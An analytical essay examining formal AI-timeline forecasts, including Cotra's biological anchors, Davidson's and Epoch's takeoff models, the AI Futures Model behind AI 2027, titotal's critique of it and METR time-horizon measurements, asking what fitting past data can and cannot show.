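Algorithmic progress affects the date more than any other single input. Cotra based her estimate of it mainly on a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained six image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019 until each performed as well as AlexNet, the earliest of them. The most recent model needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra lengthened this halving time to two or three years. She reasoned that researchers could work directly on improving their scores on an image benchmark, but could not do the same for a transformative model that did not exist yet.

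In the table, her adjustment accounts for five years, the difference between 2040 and 2045, and the 16-month figure itself for another seven. Alexander explains that later research found the measured speed of algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks. Matching AlexNet was an easy task for which researchers had already found most of the simple improvements, while much more remained to improve at the frontier.

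Alexander thinks Cotra came close on spending and hardware prices and went badly wrong only on algorithms. I think that's generous, because her rates for spending and prices together imply that computation grows 1.9-fold a year, not 3.6-fold. Over five years, that would leave her forecast of computation too low by a factor of 27, compared with a factor of about 60 for algorithms. Some of the shortfall in computation comes from developers training their models for longer, which she didn't include.

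Cotra meant these rates for the years after 2025, when she expected spending growth to slow after a rapid build-up. That slowdown hasn't come so far. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on computation was growing 4-fold a year in November 2026 and OpenAI's 3-fold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. These totals cover more than the single largest training run, so they don't test her number exactly, but they are growing much faster than a doubling every two years.

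The strange biological anchors, which attracted much of the criticism at the time, did less damage. Alexander notes that the highest and lowest roughly cancel out, and that the model gives nearly the same median if one keeps only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days. The choice of horizon still matters, because someone who had to pick one could have got 2039 or 2052.

Cotra acknowledged that, of the four main components of her model, she had spent the least time on algorithmic progress. The blogger nostalgebraist picked up on this and used algorithmic progress as an example of how a complicated model could depend on one or two numbers with little support. His main objection was that the model just assumed Moore's law would continue, but Alexander thinks he was wrong about that.

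Readers could change Cotra's inputs, so anyone could have produced something like the table above in 2020 if they had a reason to try a halving time of under eight months. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, later objected that the model used single values for algorithmic progress and the price of computation instead of distributions. Since no run of the model included very fast algorithmic progress, its range of dates was too narrow. It gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median that Alexander now considers reasonable.

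### AI that speeds up AI research

In Cotra's model, algorithms improve at the same speed whether or not AI is helping to design them. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy dropped this assumption. He wanted to know how long it would take to go from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could do all of them. His best guess was that the more capable AI would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as the less capable one.

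At Cotra's 2.5-fold annual growth, crossing that gap would take about ten years. At the 10.7-fold rate, it would take just under four. Davidson's model makes the crossing faster still through a feedback loop:

1. More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of the tasks involved in research.
2. Human researchers move to the tasks that AI can't do yet. If AI does 20% of the tasks at almost no cost, each remaining task gets 1.25 times as much human labour. At 90%, it gets ten times as much.
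3. The extra research produces better algorithms and chips, which provide more effective compute, and the loop starts again.

The loop doesn't have to run away, because ideas also get harder to find. Davidson handles this with what economists call a semi-endogenous growth model. In a simplified form, it is

growth rate of A = k × R^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the efficiency of algorithms, R is the amount of research effort and k is a constant. λ sets how much extra effort helps, and β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. If only people do research, the growth of A slows as A rises, unless R rises too. Once AI does the research, R rises along with A, because more efficient algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers. If the two rise in proportion, the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress then accelerates if λ is larger than β and slows down if λ is smaller. Any estimate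 of λ and β has to come mostly from research that people did, so using it to predict whether progress would accelerate after full automation means assuming that the same values still apply.

Alexander reports that the feedback moved the median about ten years earlier than Cotra's, to 2043. Crox's update moved it to around 2030. Alexander credits this to Epoch AI's growth figures, but Crox also guessed that the AI systems of late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks. That guess lowered the requirement for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP.

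The starting forecast for full automation was 2040. Faster growth alone moved it to late 2034, and the guess about current systems alone moved it to 2032. Together they moved it to late 2028, before Crox allowed for growth to slow down. The guess therefore moved the forecast more than the growth data did, which a reader can't tell from the final date alone.

GATE, which Epoch AI published in 2025, has a similar structure. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), both models divide research on AI software and hardware into many tasks and estimate how much effective compute separates 20% automation from 100%. The share of tasks that AI does and the computing power available for experiments and for running AI workers then determine how quickly software improves. GATE also calculates how much the economy would invest in AI, whereas Cotra had to supply a spending path herself.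 With its median parameters, GATE gives a date of 2034 for artificial general intelligence.

### The three stages of the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project stopped using the brain to estimate how much effective compute AI would need. Its members argue that by 2025 AI systems' benchmark results had become better evidence. Their model, released in December 2025, therefore starts from METR's time horizons and follows AI research through three stages.

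**Automating coding.** The first stage ends with the automated coder. The project defines this as an AI that, working alone and using at most 5% of a present-day AI company's computing power, would be as productive as all the company's human coders working without AI.

To estimate when this milestone will arrive, the developers extend the horizon trend and guess what horizon an automated coder would have. This is the same method as the one-line forecast in the first section, except that they also allow the trend to slow down or speed up. Growth in computing power, investment and staff may slow, which would delay the milestone. AI may also speed up research before it can replace every coder, which would bring the milestone forward.

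Each doubling of the horizon may also be easier than the last, even without help from AI. The argument is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. If such an AI will ever exist, the horizon has to reach infinity at a finite date, which is impossible on an exponential curve.

**Automating research taste.** Research taste is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. An automated coder lets a company write experiment code much faster, but the company still has a limited number of chips for running experiments. With better taste, it can learn more from each one it runs.

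How long this stage lasts depends on how much the shortage of chips slows research, how good the AI's taste is when the automated coder arrives, and how quickly that taste improves. The stage ends with a superhuman AI researcher, an AI that matches the best human researcher's taste and can do all the research without people.

**Growth after full automation.** In the last stage, AI improves itself until it approaches the limits of intelligence. Much depends on whether each doubling of the speed-up that AI gives to research takes more or less time than the one before. Let b be the ratio between the lengths of successive doublings, counting only improvements in research taste and holding computing power fixed. If the first doubling takes six months and b is 0.7, the doublings get shorter so quickly that even an infinite series of them would fit into 20 months:

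0.5 / (1 − 0.7) ≈ 1.67 years

If b is 1.2, ten doublings take 13 years.

The project estimates b from three quantities: how much more value the best researchers get from an experiment than average ones, how quickly AI's taste improves as effective compute grows, and how quickly ideas get harder to find. The median estimate of b is 1.2, so taste alone usually would not produce an explosion. But b is below 1 in 38% of the simulations and no higher than about 0.7 in 17%. The full model also includes growing computing power and better coding, so progress would be faster than these values of b suggest. Its outcomes range from superintelligence within months to an acceleration that stalls until more chips arrive.

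### Running the model thousands of times

These percentages come from Monte Carlo sampling, which addresses Hobbhahn's complaint about Cotra's use of single values. The developers assign uncertain parameters probability distributions. For each simulation, a computer draws a value from each distribution, runs the model with those values and records when each milestone arrives. If 30% of the simulations produce an automated coder before a certain year, the model gives that outcome a 30% chance.

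Some of the draws are correlated. The AI Futures Project assumes that if coding ability improves quickly, research taste probably does too. Among the simulations where AI coders become superhuman in 2027, 35% have a b below about 0.7, roughly twice the share among all simulations. So in the model, if superhuman coders arrive early, AI is also more likely to improve very quickly afterwards. A forecaster who estimated the arrival date and the later speed separately could easily miss this.

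Sampling covers only the uncertainty the developers include. If they draw a parameter from too narrow a range, ten thousand simulations will give a precise but overconfident result. The percentages measure only how often the developers' assumptions lead to an outcome.

The forecast date depends heavily on the shape of the horizon curve. With project lead Daniel Kokotajlo's parameters, the model's median date for an automated coder is 2029. When he changes only the curve, from superexponential to exponential, the median moves to 2034. If he also uses the recent doubling time of about four months, it moves back to 2030.

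However, Kokotajlo doubts that one should leave everything else unchanged. A superexponential curve reflects a view of what long horizons mean, and anyone who drops that view may also need to change the horizon required for an automated coder. So a standard sensitivity analysis, which changes one input at a time, can combine assumptions that nobody would hold at the same time.

### Measured, extrapolated and guessed

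All four models mix data with guesses, as the AI Futures Project admits about its own. Their inputs can be sorted roughly by source.

| Model | Measured | Extrapolated | Guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | Training computation of past models; efficiency of six image-recognition models; size of the genome | Hardware prices; data needs of larger networks | Horizon length; weights of the anchors; the slower rate for algorithms; ceiling on spending |
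| Davidson's model and GATE | Past growth in computation and in algorithmic efficiency | Continued growth; returns to research effort | Computation needed for full automation; gap between 20% and 100% of tasks |
| AI Futures Model | METR's time horizons; past computing power and staff; how fast AI passed through the human range on other measures | Horizon trend; future computing power and staff; improvement in research taste | Horizon of an automated coder; how superexponential the trend is; how far a lack of chips limits research |

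The columns overlap. Estimates of how many operations a brain performs are partly measurement and partly guesswork, and METR estimated, rather than measured, how long people take to do most of its longest tasks. Davidson guessed the 10,000-fold gap after weighing seven considerations, including how abilities change with the size of AI models and of animal brains.

A measured input isn't always safer than a guessed one. No one has shown that Hernandez and Brown measured the efficiency of image-recognition models incorrectly, but Cotra mistakenly used their result for something it didn't represent. Her medium horizon of 17 minutes to 12 days was a guess, yet Alexander still considers hours to days the most plausible range for her purposes. However, he thinks AI may need a horizon of weeks or months before it can seriously speed up its own development.

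In all these models, most of the guesses are about the threshold, which is how capable AI has to be before the important change happens, because nobody has data on that yet.

### What the equations add

Even when many of the inputs are guesses, one use of the equations is to check whether a person's beliefs are consistent. Suppose someone accepts that effective compute has been growing 10.7-fold a year, expects this to continue, and still thinks transformative AI will arrive in 2050. On the simplified path, they would also have to believe that the requirement is about 10⁵⁴ FLOP, ten trillion times the evolution anchor.

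Hardly anyone believes that. The person can reply that growth will slow, which is quite possible, but then they have to say roughly when and by how much. Someone forecasting informally could hold both the belief in fast growth and the date of 2050 for years without anyone noticing that they conflict.

A formal model also lets people express disagreements as changes to its inputs. One reader of *Draft report on AI timelines* pointed out that people who think data limits progress more than computation does can still use Cotra's model by raising the requirement and changing how quickly it falls. The reader concluded that everyone should derive their forecasts from variations on her model, instead of averaging its date with dates from other methods. That goes too far, because all the variations could share a mistake that a separate method might reveal. But the reader is right that "I think data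 is the bottleneck" is more useful with a number that other people can dispute.

The third benefit of a formal model is that when a forecast fails, the mistake is easier to find and correct. Cotra's date was probably decades too late, and six years later Alexander could identify the input mostly responsible, the paper it came from and the direction in which she had adjusted it. Crox could correct the growth rates in Davidson's model without rebuilding the rest. The AI Futures Project could attribute the gap between its two models to particular changes, and in January 2026 it corrected an error that had made its newer forecasts slightly too early. When an informal forecast is wrong, it's much harder to find the belief responsible, and the forecaster may not remember having it.

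However, this works only for inputs in the model. Cotra could have varied every parameter without learning that companies would start training their models for longer, because her equations had no term for it.

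## What does a good fit to past data show?

Forecasters can only check a model against past data. A model that would have got the last few years badly wrong probably contains a mistake. But many models may get those years right and still give very different dates for transformative AI. Critics of the timelines model behind AI 2027 argued with its developers about how much this check is worth, and METR has since published measurements that neither side had at the time.

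The AI Futures Project released the model in April 2025 along with its scenario. The model forecasts when a superhuman coder will arrive, which is a harder milestone than the automated coder in the group's later model. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a 2026 podcast interview, Lifland explains that a superhuman coder would be as useful to a company as 30 copies of every human coder it employs, each working 30 times as fast. In June 2025, a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique after reading both the code and the write-up. He concluded that the model had weak conceptual support and very little validation against data.

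### A curve that reaches infinity

The simpler of the model's two methods extends METR's 80% time horizon until it reaches a threshold the forecaster chooses. The horizon starts at 15 minutes, with an initial doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland assigned 45% probability to exponential growth, 45% to superexponential growth and 10% to growth slower than exponential.

In the superexponential version, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The first takes 4.5 months, the second about 4.1 and the third about 3.6. The developers described this rule in words, and titotal turned it into an equation. If T₀ is the length of the first doubling and α is the reduction, then n doublings take

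t = T₀ + T₀(1 − α) + … + T₀(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹ = T₀ × (1 − (1 − α)ⁿ) / α

Solving this for n and multiplying the starting horizon H₀ by 2ⁿ gives

H(t) = H₀ × (1 − αt/T₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α))

The exponent is negative, about −6.6 when α is 0.1, so the horizon grows as the bracket shrinks and becomes infinite when the bracket reaches zero. This happens at t = T₀/α, which is 45 months with the model's numbers, or January 2029 counting from April 2025.

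The starting horizon doesn't appear in T₀/α, so it has no effect on that date. A Reddit user showed the problem by changing the starting horizon in the simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The median arrival date for a superhuman coder moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still mid-2026. Under the formula above, an AI that starts at 15 nanoseconds would take 44 months to reach a horizon of 15 minutes and only one more month to reach an infinite one.

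In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that this experiment exposed a fault. He thinks the acceleration should begin only once AI can do tasks of at least several minutes, and that the developers could have built this in. The fault didn't affect the published dates, since nobody wanted to forecast from 15 nanoseconds. But it shows that the date of the infinity depends little on the measured part of the curve.

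### When the curves separate

The table compares the two main curves, which both start from 15 minutes in April 2025 and take 4.5 months to double the first time. It leaves out the model's research speed-ups, which come from AI helping to improve AI. These speed-ups made both curves steeper, so even the one the developers called exponential grew faster than an exponential.

| Months after April 2025 | Exponential | Superexponential |
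|---|---|---|
| 6 | 38 minutes | 38 minutes |
| 13 | 1.9 hours | 2.4 hours |
| 24 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | 9,900 hours |
| 44 | 220 hours | 19 billion hours |

After 13 months, the superexponential curve is only about a quarter higher. METR's measurement of a single AI is typically uncertain by a factor of two in each direction, and the curves don't differ by that much until about 19 months in, in November 2026. Before then, one more measurement could hardly show which curve was right.

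The forecast date depends heavily on the choice of curve. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need an 80% horizon of ten working years, while fellow forecaster Nikola Jurkovic thought a month and a half would be enough. On the exponential curve, AI reaches Jurkovic's threshold in January 2029 and Lifland's in May 2031. On the superexponential curve, the dates are September 2027 and May 2028, less than eight months apart even though the thresholds differ by a factor of 80.

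### Six curves through the same points

To show how little a good fit narrows the forecast, titotal fitted the superexponential formula to METR's data. He got a starting horizon of 9.5 minutes and a first doubling time of 4.6 months, with each later doubling taking 8.4% less time than the one before. He then invented an alternative called "quadexp", an exponential whose growth rate rises steadily but whose horizon always stays finite. It also has three adjustable parameters, and it fitted the data about equally well. By 2030, the superexponential curve gives an infinite horizon, while quadexp gives a horizon of a few months.

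METR's data contained only 11 points at the time, and titotal drew six curves that a reasonable person might defend. Each curve has a rationale, usually one that includes a reason for disregarding some of the points.

| Curve | Story | Reaches Jurkovic's threshold | Reaches Lifland's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperexponential | Each doubling takes 20% less time; the earliest AIs don't count | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
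| AI 2027 superexponential | Jurkovic's median parameters, with research speed-ups | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| New normal | The faster growth of 2024–2025 continues | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Quadexp | Growth speeds up gradually | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's exponential | The trend since 2019 continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Last gasp | Recent gains run out and the horizon levels off | Never | Never |

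He endorsed none of them. He argued that a modeller who can choose the function and excuse awkward data can get almost any date. Mowshowitz accepts that many curves fit, but says that everyone involved knew this and that people also choose curves for reasons outside METR's data. He adds that the AI 2027 forecast, if anything, understated the uncertainty.

The published model didn't fit the past data especially well. With the research speed-ups included, titotal found that its median superexponential curve missed the historical data and its "exponential" curve matched only loosely. He guessed that the real data would mostly fall within the model's 80% range, but thought the data shouldn't lie at the edge of that range. This objection is separate from the one about the six curves. The developers could have answered it by adjusting their parameters, but their model would then have been just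 one more curve that fits the data.

Fit to past data can still rule out some curves. METR compared several shapes for AIs released between 2019 and March 2025, and its tracker reports that an exponential matched the data much better than either a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date. This is little evidence against AI 2027, because a simple hyperbola corresponds to an α of 50% in the formula above, where each doubling takes half as long as the last, and a poor fit at 50% doesn't rule out 8% or 10%.

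*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis from early 2026, tested four shapes for the growth of AI ability: a straight line, which corresponds to an exponential horizon, two curves that bend upwards, and one that levels off. It used a method from educational testing that estimates each AI's ability and each task's difficulty together. All four shapes fit the data equally well, with a Brier score of 0.067, and predicted held-out observations almost equally well. Thomas Kwa of METR objected that the reanalysis had left out the oldest data, going back to 2019, and that some of the curves would fit those data badly. When the author added them, the scores became even closer, although none of the smooth curves captured a visible kink in the trend.

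The models tie partly because a task's length predicts poorly how hard it is for an AI. In the reanalysis, a task one standard deviation harder than usual for its length is as hard as a typical task 4.7 times as long. That much scatter makes a slight bend in the trend easy to miss.

The choice of curve affected the forecast date less here than it did among titotal's six curves. For a threshold of 125 working years at 80% success, an equal mixture of the two upward-bending curves gave an average date of April 2031, and the straight line gave one about 1.7 years later. The upward-bending curves accelerate gently, whereas most of the very early dates come from curves that reach infinity at a finite date. People choose those curves for reasons that have little to do with how well they fit past data.

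### Running the speed-ups backwards

In another test, titotal examined the model's assumption about how much AI speeds up research on algorithms. The developers assumed that this multiplier was about 1.1 in 2025 and would rise smoothly until the superhuman coder arrived. Their equation also works for earlier dates, so titotal applied it to them, which the developers had not done.

The equation implied that progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022. In the same write-up, Jurkovic estimated that chatbots and coding assistants had made algorithmic progress 3–30% faster. The developers had tried to reflect this estimate by setting the present multiplier to 1.1, but only the ratio between the multipliers at two dates affects the curve. For the equation to give 1 in 2022 and 1.1 in 2025, the multiplier for a superhuman coder would have to be only 1.17.

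This backcast is more informative than checking whether a curve passes through METR's points, because it compares one component of the model with a separate belief of the person who built it. titotal also suggested fixing the model by treating progress as the sum of a human part and an AI part, with only the AI part growing exponentially. Going back in time, the AI part would shrink towards zero, leaving ordinary human progress.

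Mowshowitz concedes that the objection seems technically correct but asks how much it matters. AI agents may be of little use until they cross some threshold of reliability and then become very useful quickly, so even if the speed-up has been small so far, it could soon be large. That's plausible, but, as he acknowledges, it isn't what the equation described. He concludes that this part needed reworking, and that people should be more sceptical about how much AI will speed up research before the superhuman coder arrives.

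Lifland told AXRP that the speed-ups were wrong, but for a different reason. The original model assumed that if AI doubles the speed of research, software improves twice as fast from then on. Unlike Davidson's earlier model, it did not account for ideas getting harder to find as algorithms improve. Correcting this mistake is one of the main reasons the group's newer model gives later dates.

The backcast showed that something was wrong with the speed-ups, but it could not have revealed that diminishing returns were missing. With titotal's repair, the model would have matched past data while still omitting them.

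### A fit that never entered the simulation

The developers preferred their second method, "benchmarks and gaps". It starts with RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks in machine learning that METR designed. The developers estimated when AI would score 1.5 on it, their figure for the best human performance, and then added guesses for how long it would take to close several gaps between that point and a superhuman coder.

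The write-up showed a logistic curve fitted to past RE-Bench scores. The developers had assumed that the curve would level off at 2.0. They reported that changing this maximum to anything between 1.75 and 2.25 made little difference, which is unsurprising because every value in that range is above the target score of 1.5. With a maximum of 1.4, AI would never reach the target. When titotal estimated the maximum from the data instead, the fitted curve showed AI already near its peak. He didn't believe this result, and offered it as evidence that nobody can find the top of an S-curve from data that cover only the bottom.

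Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo replied that a fit with a maximum of 0.5 deserved no weight, since reference solutions to the tasks already score 1.0. METR's 2026 comparison of two of Anthropic's AIs supports them. The newer one, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded in 86–100% of its attempts on four RE-Bench tasks where its predecessor had succeeded in 0–50%. Apparently, the fitted maximum was far too low and the guessed maximum was a better basis for a forecast.

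However, titotal found that the forecast did not directly use the fitted curve. In the code, each forecaster entered his own range for the date when AI would reach the target.

| Source of the date | 80% range |
|---|---|
| Fitted curve | Early 2026 to early 2027 |
| Jurkovic's input | August 2025 to November 2026 |
| Lifland's input | September 2025 to January 2031 |

titotal first called this a clear falsehood because he thought the write-up had left out these inputs. He later found them in one of its tables, withdrew the accusation and apologised. He still thought most readers would assume that the simulation used the result of the fit.

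Lifland said the fit had "informed" the estimates and agreed to make this clear. He defended using judgement to adjust a calculation when the forecaster knows things that aren't in the data. Mowshowitz also considers this legitimate, although he found Jurkovic's range unreasonably early. But because of the adjustment, even a perfect match to past RE-Bench scores would have been evidence for a curve that the simulation never used.

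The graph that many people took to be the AI 2027 forecast showed a curve rising through METR's points. Lifland confirmed that the simulation had not produced this curve, which was only meant to give a rough sense of the model. The caption said that each doubling gets 15% easier, whereas the model used 10%. The graph also left out the two oldest AIs and gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the newest, a horizon of 30 minutes when it should have been 15. When Lifland compared the curve with simulations that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, as in the scenario, he agreed that it wasn't representative. Kokotajlo had by then plotted a newly released AI on the graph and called the result consistent with the superexponential prediction, though he said it was far too early to tell.

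### How much should the past count?

Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 for the mistakes he found. They also dropped one of their arguments for superexponential growth, which was that companies now release AIs sooner after training than they used to. Titotal pointed out that shorter delays make progress look faster than it is when plotted by release date. If one AI came out seven months after it finished training and the next came out after one month, their release dates are six months closer together than the dates they finished training.

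The two developers still considered a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 a serious possibility. They wanted more validation too, but said it wasn't feasible for every factor they considered important. Lifland's revised version, which became public the same month, had medians of 2029 and 2030 for its two methods and still put the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 at roughly 25–40%.

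In his interview with AXRP, Lifland says he set the original 10% reduction crudely because it seemed roughly reasonable. For the newer model, he first wrote down how hard he thought various jumps would be, such as from one-minute to five-minute tasks or from 100-year to 500-year tasks, and then worked out what those beliefs implied for the curve. He thinks the second jump is easier because an AI that can plan and correct itself for 100 years already has most of the skills it needs for 500.

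He gives some weight to a good match with past data but is conflicted about how much. His main reason for expecting superexponential growth is the argument that horizons must eventually become infinite, and he would believe this whether or not the trend had sped up recently. He suspects that tuning the curve to data his belief doesn't depend on would be a bit like cheating.

Mowshowitz thinks titotal demanded too close a match to past data in several places, because the superexponential curves describe something that hasn't started yet. An equation for what happens once AI can work alone for days needn't also describe 2022. He compares titotal's standard to the one physicists need for landing on the moon, and says modellers should have to justify a choice only if it changes the result.

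He has a point about the very old data, but the original superexponential curve began to accelerate as soon as the simulation started, so comparing it with recent measurements was fair. The revised version often delays the acceleration until horizons are longer. This fits Lifland's argument better, since the argument is strongest for very long tasks, but it also makes the idea harder to test, because the curve is an ordinary exponential until the acceleration begins.

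titotal also had an objection that doesn't depend on fit. With the original numbers, the horizon rises from 1,000 to 10,000 working years in about five weeks, before counting any help from AI in research. He asked what could cause this, because a company can't acquire much more computing power, data or staff in five weeks. Lifland's answer about skills explains why later doublings might be easier, but it doesn't explain why they should keep getting easier at a constant rate.

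The interviewer, Daniel Filan, put the main difficulty to Lifland, that someone with different intuitions could fit the past data equally well with a model in which the horizon becomes infinite in 2045. Lifland replied that this problem was unavoidable until forecasters found a trend that more of them agreed on how to extend.

### What newer measurements add

The first tests came within months. In August 2025, a LessWrong user pointed out in *tdko's Shortform* that GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, while the superexponential line on the AI 2027 graph reached four hours by the end of that year. This was strong evidence against the line on the graph, but the simulation hadn't produced that line. Both curves in the earlier table give 28 minutes for August 2025, close to the measured 25.

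In January 2026, titotal remarked that METR's exponential had held. Growth in time horizons had kept its general exponential shape, but it was faster than the original trend. That month, a METR researcher wrote that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the first paper, which means doubling about every three and a half months. At the original rate of doubling every seven months, they would have grown only 2.4-fold.

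The most useful comparison comes from May 2026, when METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker. Second-hand reports put the model's 80% horizon at 3.1 hours. For that month, 13 months after April 2025, the simple exponential gives 1.9 hours and the superexponential gives 2.4 hours, both below the reported figure.

The measured horizon was also far below the two fastest of titotal's six curves, which reach 250 hours, or a month and a half of working time, by the middle of 2026. Measurement error could not plausibly explain a gap that large. One of these curves was the AI 2027 forecast with research speed-ups, which was too high by a factor of about 80. The version without speed-ups came close, so they were probably most of the problem, which agrees with what Lifland later said about them. METR's seven-month trend was too slow, since it would have raised the horizon from 15 minutes to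 only about 54 minutes.

Smaller differences are harder to interpret because METR's measurements also depend on modelling choices. METR examined these choices for Claude Opus 4.6, whose 50% horizon it had estimated at about 12 hours.

| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| None | 11 h 59 min |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | about 9 h |
| Correct for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
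| Use only private tasks | 7 h 11 min |
| Use only private tasks and correct for errors | 5 h 20 min |

In the second row, better results on short tasks oddly lower the horizon. This happens because METR's curve assumes that an AI almost never fails very easy tasks. If it does fail a few, the curve becomes shallower, which moves the 50% point towards longer tasks. *How to game the METR plot* describes a related problem with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model succeeded on nearly 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, yet its 50% horizon was 59 minutes because it failed every task between two and four hours.

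METR's estimates of how long the tasks would take people are often wrong by a factor of two or more, and about a fifth are wrong by more than a factor of four. The longest tasks on the list are therefore likely to include many whose lengths METR overestimated. The correction for this is very uncertain, and METR warns against relying on the exact figures.

The 80% horizon, which AI 2027 uses, is no more reliable. Reasonable alternative curves raise it by up to 100% for recent AIs, much more than the difference between 1.9 and 2.4 hours. METR also found that giving each AI its own slope, as its standard method does, predicts held-out tasks slightly worse than using one slope for all AIs. Separate slopes fit the tasks used to estimate them more closely, but partly by fitting noise.

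The past data can also change. When METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, its time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), this shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different range of difficulty, and it considers the new set better overall. A model that fitted the old series would have looked too slow against the new one, even though the AIs themselves had not changed.

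By May, the tasks limited what METR could measure, because none took a person more than about 30 hours and the best AIs could do most of them. The curves for AI 2027 separate most clearly above 16 hours, where METR no longer trusted its measurements. The November 2026 update extended the measurable range and reported a horizon of about a work week for the best AIs. That probably means between four and ten hours at 80% success, since the ratio between the reported horizon and the 80% horizon varies from one AI to another. For September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra came out, the original exponential gives 3.4 hours and the superexponential gives 5.7. The four-to-ten-hour estimate is slightly above the first figure and includes the second, but this is weak evidence because METR had changed its tasks again.

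A related forecast failed much faster. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* concerns tasks that an AI must do without first writing out its reasoning. Using data from 2019 to April 2026, the researchers had expected the time horizon for such tasks to pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 by the end of the decade. Their rough estimate for Astra, released in September 2026, was 15 to 40 minutes. Although they had seven years of data, they did not foresee a jump that came less than six months later.

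### Refitting the survivors

Measurements since 2025 have counted against some models. Horizons in 2026 were much shorter than titotal's hyperexponential curve and the AI 2027 curve with its original speed-ups required. A test that eliminates models like these is worth running, and the developers could have run titotal's backcast before publishing.

Choosing between the remaining models is harder because modellers can adjust their parameters after each new result. Suppose the May 2026 figure of 3 hours 6 minutes is exactly right. An exponential that starts from 15 minutes in April 2025 passes through it if the doubling time is 3.6 months instead of 4.5. The superexponential curve, in which each doubling still takes 10% less time than the last, passes through it if the first doubling takes 4.1 months. Both values are well inside the range of 2.5 to 9 months that the AI 2027 forecasters considered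 plausible from the start.

After this adjustment, both curves pass exactly through the first and last points. For April 2027, the exponential gives 26 hours and the superexponential gives 84. The exponential reaches Lifland's ten-year threshold in early 2030, while the superexponential reaches it in early 2028 and becomes infinite that September.

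## Can a formal model show that its own concepts are correct?

The two refitted curves agree with the measurements so far, yet they reach a horizon of ten working years about two years apart. Running either one again with cleaner code or more simulations wouldn't tell anyone which to believe. The same goes for everything a modeller decides before the calculation starts, such as which variables to include, what causes what, and which threshold counts as arrival. These decisions are the model's concepts, and there is a short argument that a model can't show whether they are right:

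1. A model derives its results from its concepts and its inputs.
2. Any check that uses only the model takes those concepts for granted.
3. A check that takes a concept for granted cannot show that the concept fits the world.
4. Therefore, no check that uses only the model can show that its concepts fit the world.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but each of them needs some qualification.

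### Testing the premises

The first premise is close to a definition, but programs don't always do what their builders intended. The code behind AI 2027's timelines contained a bug in how it filled in the speed-up from AI between 2025 and the arrival of a superhuman coder, so part of its forecast came from a mistake rather than from any concept. Such exceptions don't help the modeller, because a result that comes from a bug is even worse evidence for the concepts.

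Including rival concepts in a model makes the second premise look doubtful, but the model still takes its set of options for granted. Users of the AI Futures Model can choose a horizon curve that is exponential, superexponential or slower than exponential. Every option describes progress towards the automated coder as growth in a time horizon, so no setting represents the view that horizons measure the wrong thing. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) makes the general point in a discussion of catastrophic risks. It says that an argument can allow for a mistake in one of its parts, for example by offering a second route to the same conclusion, but can't fully allow for its own failure, because that would take another argument at a higher level.

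AI 2027 suggests that going from week-long to year-long tasks might be about twice as easy as going from hour-long to week-long ones. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) checks whether this fits the rule that each doubling of task length takes 10% less time than the last. Each of the two steps is roughly six doublings, so under the rule the second takes 0.9⁶, or about 0.53, times as long as the first, which matches the claim. But titotal still doubts the claim, because AI learns from examples and there are far more tutorials for short tasks than for year-long ones, and the arithmetic can't settle that disagreement.

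The third premise is true only of showing that a concept is right. A check that assumes a concept can still show that it is wrong, just as mathematicians assume a statement in order to derive a contradiction from it. A model that passes many such checks deserves slightly more trust than one that nobody has checked. But a consistent model can still describe the world incorrectly. Lord Kelvin used the Earth's temperature and the way rock conducts heat to calculate that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. Nobody then knew about radioactive decay, which heats the Earth from within, and repeating the calculation could not have revealed it.

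The argument therefore holds, but it covers only checks that use the model alone. Modellers can also look at the world.

### Why a match with the world isn't proof

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argue in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* that even comparing a model with observations can't establish that it is true. They wrote about models of groundwater and rock chemistry, including those used to assess a proposed nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. They use "verification" to mean demonstrating truth, which is much more than checking that code does what its description says. They accept that the purely mathematical parts of a program may be verifiable.

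Their main reason is that these models describe open systems, meaning that things outside the model can affect the result. Suppose a colleague says she will stay home and revise a paper if it rains. It rains, but she isn't home, because her mother has died. Her statement described her plans honestly but left out emergencies. A forecast that horizons will reach a month by 2028 also leaves out wars, new laws and chip shortages, and nobody could list everything that might interfere.

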